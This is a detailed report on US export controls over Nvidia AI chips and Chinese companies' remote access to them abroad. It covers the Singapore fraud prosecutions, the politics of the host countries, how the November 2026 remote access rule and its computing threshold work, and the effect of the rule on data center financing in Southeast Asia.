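In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men in a case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government had begun investigating after an anonymous tip that companies were exporting such servers to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, though the government said it did not know where the servers had ended up.

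The servers came from the American companies Dell and Super Micro and passed through Singapore-based companies before going to Malaysia. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors charged four companies with false representation on July 1, 2026, and the authorities had by then seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars (about $44 million).

A fifth person appeared in court on November 13. He had been a director or senior manager of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, one of the four companies charged in July. Police said he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Prosecutors brought 41 charges, one for each transaction, and each carries up to 10 years in prison. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies, AsiaOne reports.

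If each server held eight accelerators, a common design, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips, roughly a fifth of the number Aolani planned to install for ByteDance. But the authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the courts have not yet established what was in them.

Singapore can bring fraud charges against suspected smugglers without enforcing US law. A company commits a crime there if it lies to a supplier to get servers, even if Singapore does not restrict the export of those servers. But a neocloud that truthfully tells its supplier that ByteDance will rent its chips in Malaysia has not committed fraud, so these charges give Singapore's government no means of stopping ordinary rentals.

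### The Megaspeed inquiry in Singapore

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations related to server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

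US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore learned of their interest only on June 24, 2025, when BIS carried out its check at the company. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes the check as voluntary. Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

Singapore's police could not rely on the companies' declarations, so they needed records from the servers' origin and final destination. They asked Super Micro for information, but the ministry says the company's cooperation was limited. In July 2025 Singapore asked US authorities for help. From September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, but it had received little by November 2026.

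The prime minister made the same complaint more mildly in Canberra, saying of Singapore's requests, "Not all of it was forthcoming." US prosecutors may have been protecting their own criminal investigation, since sharing evidence can reveal what they know. Even so, the complaint weakens any suggestion that Singapore alone was slow to act. Each government had part of the evidence, and Singapore could not trace the servers past Malaysia without help.

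In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, as well as six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began.

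### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand has welcomed Chinese data centers more openly than any other country in the region, at least judging by the size of its approval for TikTok. It did not copy US export controls, so data centers there faced no equivalent local restriction on using powerful chips.

Washington is also suspicious of Thailand, as shown by the White House accusation against Moonshot and the listing of Megaspeed's Thai company. Because Thailand has few controls of its own, it has little information to show whether chips were used in the country or diverted to China.

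Indonesia has treated Chinese cloud companies partly as a source of local investment and training, and President Prabowo showed official support for Alibaba and Tencent by attending the signing of their agreement with GoTo. Indonesia's data-residency rules concern where data is located, not the nationality of the companies that use the chips.

In trade frameworks announced in 2025, Indonesia and Thailand each agreed to cooperate with the US on export controls. Such an agreement can support information sharing or joint inspections, but it does not by itself make an Nvidia server a controlled good under Indonesian or Thai law.

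Brazil has less reason to please Washington. In mid-2025 President Trump raised the US tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50%. ByteDance's campus in Ceará is in an export processing zone, where companies get tax advantages in return for selling mainly abroad. The project brings Brazil construction work and demand for the region's wind power, whether or not the campus contains Nvidia's best chips.

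The new US license requirement applies to the exporter, so it does not depend on help from any of these governments. If Nvidia needs a license to deliver chips to Bangkok, Thailand's lack of a chip law no longer affects the delivery much. Local cooperation matters more after delivery, when US officials want to check that the chips are still there and find out who is using them.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

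Before Gulf governments began making large chip agreements with Washington, they welcomed Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba's cloud business in Saudi Arabia, for example, is a joint venture led by the Saudi telecom company stc.

From November 2023, US license requirements gave Washington a strong bargaining position. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. Around the end of 2023 it promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and it then sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement with security assurances, worked out with the US and UAE governments.

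In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and the Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to those of the US, including strong protections against diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that BIS would monitor.

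These terms are meant to keep anyone from shipping the chips to China. Their reporting requirements can also give BIS information about what happens to the chips after delivery, which it lacked for most rentals in Malaysia.

But the conditions apply only to the companies that receive the licenses. Alibaba could keep its cloud region in Dubai, and the Emirati developer Damac reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power. The Emirates therefore kept its Chinese clouds while its largest AI company moved closer to the US. To stop all Chinese use of Nvidia chips, a Gulf government would need a rule that also covered private companies like Damac.

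### What the host governments gain and risk

Malaysia has the most to lose of any Southeast Asian country because data centers make up so much of its new investment. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects, or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

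Only 55 of the 117 approved data centers were operating in November 2026. Together, the 117 could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, but that figure probably overstates what companies will build. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators in the region sign up for more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and reserve about half of that capacity for Chinese clients. This estimate comes from one unnamed person, though it is consistent with ByteDance's large share of DayOne's business.

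Malaysia can't easily choose between its American and Chinese investors. Across all industries, American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment approved in those nine months, and Chinese and Singaporean companies for about 38 billion each. Some of the Singaporean money may come from Chinese or American companies with subsidiaries in Singapore. Losing American chips would hurt Malaysia's data centers whoever their customers were, while excluding Chinese customers would leave some planned buildings without tenants.

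Singapore's government is less concerned about the Chinese rentals than about the city's reputation. It wants banks, manufacturers and technology companies to keep routing their business through Singapore, and it fears that a few dishonest traders could make every order from there look suspicious. So it prosecutes fraud and invites US inspections, but refuses to enforce another country's controls on its behalf. If it enforced every foreign government's controls, China could also ask it to apply Chinese restrictions against American companies.

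The Gulf states can give up more of their Chinese business because they can pay for construction themselves. They most need chips, which no Chinese company can yet supply on Nvidia's scale. Thailand and Brazil depend more on ByteDance to pay for their largest projects, so if they promised to exclude Chinese users, they would lose the investor as well as the tenant.

Anwar said in the November interview that foreign investors that want Malaysia to protect their supply chains should pay for it: "You pay. We are getting smart as a business." In early December he told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the US restrictions, which he said could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

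## The US remote access rule of November 2026

BIS filed its remote access rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

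The most important addition to the EAR is section 744.24, which requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Section 744.24 of the BIS rule controls the chips that provide remote computing. It does not make the computing itself an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule that way. An engineer in Hangzhou who logs in to a cluster in Norway is still using a service, but the cluster's owner may need a license for the machines. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old cloud exemption without abolishing it.

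### What section 744.24 covers

Under section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to or for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Computing power is significant when it exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

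The control covers accelerators classified under 3A090, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply. A server maker in Taiwan therefore can't avoid the control by building a covered American chip into a mostly Taiwanese machine.

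The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be in almost any country. A cluster in Norway that serves ByteDance is covered in the same way as one in Malaysia. Johnson incorrectly describes the rule as restricting data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

The rule appears not to cover data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a delivery from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company can apparently still rent the chips in US data centers without a license.

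What a company knows matters at the time of each transaction and at every step in the supply chain. For example, Aivres would need a license to send racks to Aolani if it knew that ByteDance would use them. A seller that had read about ByteDance's lease would struggle to claim it did not know. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects sellers and data centers to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

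The control covers indirect access, including access through an intermediary. Datasection, the Japanese company whose main customer is reportedly Tencent, sells most of its computing through an intermediary in Tokyo. Datasection's suppliers need a license if they know that Tencent is the final user.

The words "to or for" may also cover computing done for a company that never accesses the cluster. If a Singapore company trained a model to Tencent's specifications and sent Tencent the finished weights, the computing would arguably be for Tencent, even though Tencent never logged in.

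### Changes of use and linked sites

BIS also wanted to cover data centers that buy chips for one group of customers and later rent them to another. If a neocloud bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve European banks and wants to offer them to Alibaba in 2027, it needs a license first. The change of customer counts as an in-country transfer even if nobody moves the chips. The requirement also applies to anyone who had no part in the original purchase, such as a company that bought the servers secondhand.

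An operator could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network so that they work as one. Two sites with 500 H100s each would together exceed the threshold if a Chinese customer used them for one training run.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. This suggests that an operator should add up all its Chinese customers' chips at a site. If three such customers each rented 300 H100s there, the total would be 900. None of them would exceed the threshold alone, so the result would depend on whether BIS counts by customer or by data center.

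The threshold is a computing speed, so it does not depend on how long the rental lasts. A customer could use 700 H100s continuously for three years without reaching it, but could reach it by using 800 for an afternoon.

### Recommender systems and license reviews

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. ByteDance probably benefits most, since TikTok needs recommendations for every user's feed. Alibaba could use the exemption for product suggestions on its shopping sites.

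A customer can use the same accelerators to rank videos and train a chatbot on the same day. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to trust its customer or monitor the work. The operator can see how busy the chips are, but from outside, training a large recommender can look much like training a language model.

Under section 744.24, a neocloud that wants to buy an H100 and rent it to Alibaba will have its license application judged case by case. Alibaba faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same chip for its own data center abroad. US regulations therefore still favor renting over owning, even though BIS intended the rule to close the rental gap.

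### How many chips make 12 million

The TPP figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for dense operations. A chip's TPP can differ by precision, and the regulation uses the highest value.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 334 |
| B200 in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 54,000 | 223 |

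Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* supports the H100 figure. It equates 790 million TPP, the basic country cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, so the new threshold equals about 760 chips.

The B300 scores higher than the B200 because it is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mainly to run models. It is hardly any faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A customer that stays just below the threshold therefore gets about a third less 16-bit computing from B300s than from H100s.

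ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 36,000 B200s in 500 racks of 72, with an aggregate TPP of 1.44 billion, or 120 times the threshold. It would take only five of those racks to exceed the threshold. The cluster would also have used 1.8 times Malaysia's basic cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. Even the smallest known rental with a published chip count, ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway, is about seven times the threshold.

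The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, had an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, equal to about 1,700 H100s, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The exception covered quantities that did not present significant security risks, and it excluded companies headquartered in China. The new threshold is less than half as high, but Chinese companies can use chips that fall under it.

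### Training a model below the threshold

BIS intends the rule to keep Chinese companies from having enough computing power abroad for "training or running" advanced models. Training and running a model need very different amounts of hardware, so the same threshold affects them differently.

At full speed, 757 H100s can do about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice they do fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. DeepSeek got roughly 35% of the theoretical speed when it trained its V3 model, and the estimates here assume the same. At that rate, a cluster just below the threshold does about 8 × 10^24 useful operations a year.

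The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. For xAI's Grok 4, which took far more operations, the table uses an estimate by Epoch AI.

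| Model | Released | Operations in training | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | About 60 years |

A Chinese company could therefore train a model like Kimi K2 on rented chips without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. The table leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which would require more time or other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, nearly three times what the threshold allows, and finished sooner.

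The threshold is a much more serious obstacle to training frontier models. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 167,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, or 220 times the threshold. ByteDance could complete the same run in about six months with all the B200s planned for Malaysia. The leading models of late 2026 probably took even more compute than Grok 4.

Renting below the threshold at many unconnected sites would not help much. In a training run, the chips constantly exchange results, so the sites would have to work together over a network. That would very likely make them linked data centers, which BIS would count as one.

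### Running a model below the threshold

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and some room for the conversations it is handling. Their aggregate TPP is about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. A customer with 757 H100s could run 47 copies.

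DeepSeek has published figures that show how many people such a cluster could serve. Over 24 hours in February 2025, it ran its app, website and service for developers on an average of about 1,800 H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. The H800s produced 168 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. At the same efficiency, 757 chips would produce about 70 billion tokens a day, enough for 70 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

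DeepSeek's V3 is somewhat smaller than a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek gained some efficiency by spreading the work over many servers. A company with a less efficient system might manage only half as much, which would still be a large business for a foreign subsidiary.

Separate sites are also more useful for running models than for training them, because copies of a running model don't need to communicate with each other. Three unconnected sites just below the threshold could have handled DeepSeek's peak load in that period. But if a company automatically sends each request to whichever site has spare capacity, it is balancing workloads between the sites, so BIS might treat them as linked. The company could reduce this risk by giving each site its own customers, though this would leave some chips idle.

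The threshold therefore restricts training AI models much more effectively than running them. It limits how many people a Chinese company can serve from rented chips abroad, which matters to ByteDance because it wants hundreds of millions of users. But BIS also worries about cyber-espionage, weapons design and disinformation, and a small team could run an advanced model on a few servers for any of these. The older controls on weapons and military intelligence would still apply, but the team would use too little computing to alert anyone.

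BIS could not easily fix this by lowering the threshold. To cover a single copy of a trillion-parameter model, it would have to require licenses for rentals of 16 H100s. At $3 per chip per hour, such a rental costs about $35,000 a month, which many small companies can afford. Operators would then have to investigate the ownership of far more customers, and BIS would have to review far more applications.

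SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be a sensible response to the threshold as long as they can get enough chips in China for the training.

### The deadline for existing services

Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or reduce the service to a level that doesn't require one. Nscale, for example, could keep renting about 300 of its 2,304 B200s in Norway to ByteDance without a license if it had no other Chinese customers there or at linked sites.

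An operator must have the license by the deadline, and a pending application is not enough. The EAR generally give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, so even an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could still be waiting in mid-February.

Operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening their supply of chips instead of declaring the existing service illegal. It could refuse to license their next purchases or put them on the Entity List. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS mentions listings and temporary export bans for foreigners involved in evasion.

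This threat is strongest against a growing company. In November 2026, Aolani still had to finance Nvidia chips for ByteDance, so it could lose most of its planned business. An operator with a finished cluster and no plans to expand has less to lose, but it would still need replacements when chips failed. Its lenders might also object to the risk of it being put on a US blacklist.

Chips already on their way when the rule took effect had a separate grace period. Shipments that met certain conditions could go ahead until December 21, 2026. This helped buyers whose servers were at sea on November 19, but not those that had only placed an order.

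### The dispute over past deployments

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If BIS could show that some earlier deliveries needed a license, operators might face penalties for rentals they had thought were lawful.

BIS's record supports the operators. The agency had treated remote computing as a service since 2009, and it kept that position in 2023 even though it knew Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. Wiley Rein concludes that US export controls did not bar such remote access until November 2026.

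BIS also describes section 744.24 as establishing "new restrictions". BIS would have had little reason to create a new license requirement if the old rules already covered every large rental. The 90-day period suggests that they did not, since regulators do not normally give companies three months to continue something that was already illegal.

However, some past deals may be harder to defend. In the new rule, BIS describes existing law as requiring a license for chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. It could argue that an operator that bought machines for one Chinese company's exclusive use had bought them for that company. This argument would be weak against a neocloud with many customers, but stronger against a lessor whose Chinese customer had chosen the machines and paid for most of them in advance, as Apex may have done with Megaspeed.

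An old violation can also create risks for people who had no part in it, under the same rule that BIS cited in its warning about Ascend chips. A bank that refinances a cluster in 2027 may therefore want to know whether the chips needed a license in 2025.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers still needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains. Some sellers may have been confused about this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, data centers that may have received chips without a required license could keep using them "until further notice".

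Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the reprieve covers only "bona fide operators", a term the guidance does not define. The reprieve has no end date. It allows a data center to keep its machines running for now, but it does not make an unlicensed delivery lawful.

### The license requirement for five countries

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement depends on the destination, not on the 12 million threshold. A supplier may therefore need a license to send a Malaysian university one server with eight H100s, even if no Chinese company will ever use the server.

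The provision excludes companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries. An American cloud company can therefore keep receiving Nvidia chips in Johor without a license under this provision, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. In return, the US government gets monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

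The exclusion does not apply to section 744.24. If the American company planned to rent ByteDance 1,000 H100s in Johor, its supplier would still need a license because the customer is ByteDance. For Aolani, which is not American, a new shipment to Malaysia requires a license because of both the country and the customer. Nscale's Norwegian site and Datasection's sites in Japan and Australia are affected only if they serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

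The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chinese customers could move to a country without a license requirement, but that country might then be added to the list. BIS also promised to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and said they could face consequences including import restrictions and a worse position in the US export control system.

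### Chip design and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company could also try to get accelerators by designing its own chips in Singapore and having TSMC make them. Even before the new rule, chip factories and packaging companies had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data center accelerators, unless the designer was approved or other evidence showed otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. This is meant to give the US government more oversight of companies that use factories in third countries.

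BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. It kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which it needs to control accelerators made in Taiwan, but removed the separate control on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Japan therefore does not face that control when it transfers the weights to China.

### Three ways Alibaba could use a data center in Tokyo

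The rule's effect on Alibaba depends on who owns the chips. Tokyo is a simple example because Japan is not one of the five countries with a new license requirement. In Johor, Malaysia, Alibaba or its supplier would also face that requirement.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Main control on new H100s | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own region | Alibaba | Headquarters test | Presumption of denial |
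| Hall leased to Alibaba | Alibaba | Headquarters test | Presumption of denial |
| Rented capacity that Alibaba resells | Neocloud | Section 744.24, above the threshold | Case by case |

The new rule changes little for new H100s in a region that Alibaba owns, because suppliers have needed a license to sell them to Alibaba since November 2023. The February 17 deadline for existing services could matter for older chips. If Alibaba had lawfully bought 1,000 H100s before November 2023 and still used them for its own models, the region would be providing computing above the threshold to a Chinese company. Read literally, the rule would require Alibaba to get a license by the deadline to continue.

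Alibaba can buy hardly any H100s, so a threat to restrict its future chip purchases would put little pressure on it. But it can still buy ordinary servers for its foreign regions, and an Entity List designation for the parent company would put those purchases at risk too. This gives Alibaba a reason to take the deadline seriously.

If Alibaba leases an empty hall and brings its own servers, the landlord does not buy or transfer any chips. Alibaba's suppliers still need export licenses, but the landlord does not need one for the lease. If the landlord also provides the accelerators, it is supplying computing power, so section 744.24 applies to its machines. A landlord that leases to a neocloud should also find out who the neocloud's customers are, because the neocloud may be unable to pay the rent if it loses them.

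Reselling is harder to classify. Suppose a Japanese neocloud rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba Cloud, which resells all the computing power to Japanese game companies. No Chinese company trains or runs a model on the chips, so the arrangement does not seem to create the danger that BIS describes. But the neocloud is providing computing power to Alibaba, and the rule covers access provided "to or for" a Chinese company. The neocloud would be wise to apply for a license and explain who the final users are.

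Alibaba could avoid some of this uncertainty by selling the game companies only its software and letting them contract directly with the neocloud, which would then be providing the computing to Japanese companies. BIS might still object if Alibaba controlled the machines or could use them whenever the game companies weren't using them.

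## First effects of the rule and the dispute over it

The rule affected lending first. Operators that already supply Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get licenses or cut back, but banks began reviewing data center loans as soon as the US government announced the rule on November 16, 2026. Nine days later, Bloomberg reported that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders.

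### Loans on hold

Several bankers reviewing deals that depended on Chinese customers said on November 17 that they had put the deals on hold or decided not to take part, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). Lenders had long known that Washington might cut Chinese companies off from data centers in Southeast Asia, but had kept lending. Some were already nervous before the rule came out because of a recent sell-off in AI investments.

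*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of the four loans. The largest by far, at up to $6.6 billion, is for Bridge Data Centres, which rents data center space to ByteDance in Malaysia and belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital. Some lenders want to do more checks before joining it. One bank decided not to join a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba.

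The third loan is the $480 million that Aolani wants for ByteDance's chips. The Business Times reported that bankers at five lenders had discussed withdrawing or declining to join because they feared violating the new restrictions. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so the project could proceed in full compliance with the rule. The fourth is probably a $300 million loan for a data center in Thailand, since the amount fits what is left of the $7.8 billion. A private credit fund withdrew from that loan, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026).

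Bridge's loan makes up about 85% of the $7.8 billion total, so the total is a poor guide to how many projects have stalled. As of November 29, nobody had reported a canceled deal.

A fifth loan is in trouble, although no Chinese customer has been named. Zankore, a new Indonesian neocloud backed by Nvidia, Nokia and the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September for Nvidia hardware but has not drawn any of the money. Its lenders are asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and whether Zankore can rent them out from there, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report.

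The rule added to trouble that Zankore already had with its loan. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five banks that had committed the money planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October, and that they missed that target more than two weeks before the rule appeared. Nvidia has promised to buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity that Zankore can't sell over six years, but the terms were unfinished. The promise would protect lenders if Zankore had too few customers, but it would help much less if BIS refused a license, because Zankore would then have no new chips to rent to anyone.

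Lenders are also asking about a site in South Korea, which is not one of the five countries that now need a license. PaleBlueDot, a California neocloud, is seeking about $600 million for a project there to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. At the price of the Aolani hardware, that would buy about 8,600 B200s, almost 29 times the threshold for remote use. PaleBlueDot would probably need a license unless Xiaohongshu used the chips for its recommendation system, which the rule exempts. A lender would therefore have to find out what Xiaohongshu plans to run.

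| Borrower | Site | Loan | Chinese customer | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia | Up to $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders making more checks |
| Zankore | Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Signed, nothing drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asking about a license |
| Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | $480 million | ByteDance | Work frozen |
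| Digital Halo | Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| Not named | Thailand | $300 million | Not named | One fund withdrew |

### New terms for borrowers

Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the draft of Bridge's loan that makes Bridge responsible for following US chip rules, including the Entity List, and would let the banks declare Bridge in default if they found a breach. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the banks' head offices in New York decided on the clause before news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's founder. The clause therefore also came before the rule. Bridge had previously sold computing capacity to Megaspeed, which gave its lenders a separate reason to worry.

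About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said in mid-November that their firms had not changed their terms, and that American banks would face the greater risk if something went wrong. But Manoj Purush, who runs the law firm Reed Smith's Singapore office, told Reuters that lenders may now require borrowers to show a US license before drawing money to buy chips. Data center operators may also ask customers to say who will use the computing power and to report any change. Two people told Reuters that lenders may lean toward canceling a signed loan if a neocloud fails to get a license and has not yet drawn the money.

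A failed contract can cost an operator much more than the exit fee. Purush pointed out that an operator could lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved electricity, construction and interest. Aolani is especially exposed to this risk because its business depends heavily on ByteDance.

### How long the slowdown may last

Loan bankers in Singapore expect lending for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to 12 months. According to Faisal, the credit rating agency S&P wrote on November 24 that lenders and operators would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule immediately. Young (2026) reports in *‘Chilling effect’* that analysts at the brokerage CGSI expect investment to slow mainly "as investors await licensing clarity".

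The slowdown has also affected companies that were not seeking new loans. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its plan to list its shares in the US. A deal by DBS, a Singapore bank, to transfer the risk of about $1 billion of loans to investors has also slowed. A group including Blackstone may lower its offer for a set of data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, CFi.CN reports.

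Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders are not retreating from the region. Dealogic, a data company, counted $36.9 billion of borrowing for data centers in Asia Pacific from the start of 2026 to December 2, up 45% from 2025. But the rule was two weeks old by then, and nearly all of that borrowing came before it, so the figure can't show whether the rule has reduced lending.

Estimates of how much business depends on Chinese companies vary widely. The French bank Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans to data centers in Southeast Asia since 2023, of which $3.6 billion, or 7.5%, went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of the region's data center capacity with links to China at between 32% and 63%. Natixis may have counted only projects with obvious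 Chinese links. For example, if ByteDance fills most of a building owned by an American investment firm, a lender may record the loan for that building as American.

### License applications

AsiaOne reported that by early December, neoclouds were rushing to get licenses and the data center operators that house their servers were asking the US government for clarity. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, said it would work with the Singapore government to obtain the clearances and licenses it needs. These accounts describe no company that has received a license. BIS's first decisions will matter a great deal because "case-by-case review" can mean anything from routine approval to routine refusal.

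Operators could also move projects out of the five countries, which would remove the license requirement for a neocloud with no large Chinese customers. Moving would not help Aolani, because BIS applies the control on remote use worldwide. PaleBlueDot chose South Korea before the rule came out and still faces questions from lenders.

### What Chinese companies expect

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, according to the Reuters report on their 2027 budgets. They may struggle to spend all of it, since Huawei can't make enough accelerators to meet demand in China.

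In warning that its major releases could come more than a year apart, Moonshot assumes that it will lose all its foreign capacity. But it could still rent enough chips below the threshold to train another model like Kimi K2. The new rule would hurt Moonshot more if it trains its next models with many times as much computing power, as it presumably intends to.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects Chinese AI companies and the region's lenders to lose most. She notes that Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing in Southeast Asia. Lenders and Chinese customers therefore depend on each other. A bank that stops lending can take capacity away from ByteDance before BIS has refused any license.

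### Beijing's response

Two Chinese ministries objected to the rule on November 17. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the US was applying its law to dealings between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the US had departed from what the two countries' presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

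President Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping there for the third time in 2026, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. January 10, 2027, is an obvious date to watch because the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends then. Beijing could also let its matching suspension of export controls on 16 American entities lapse.

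The Chinese government may be less unhappy with the new rule than it sounds, because it wants large technology companies to use Chinese chips and told them in 2025 to stop buying certain Nvidia ones. The rule also pushes these companies toward Chinese chips, though probably faster than Chinese chipmakers can supply them.

### The case for the rule

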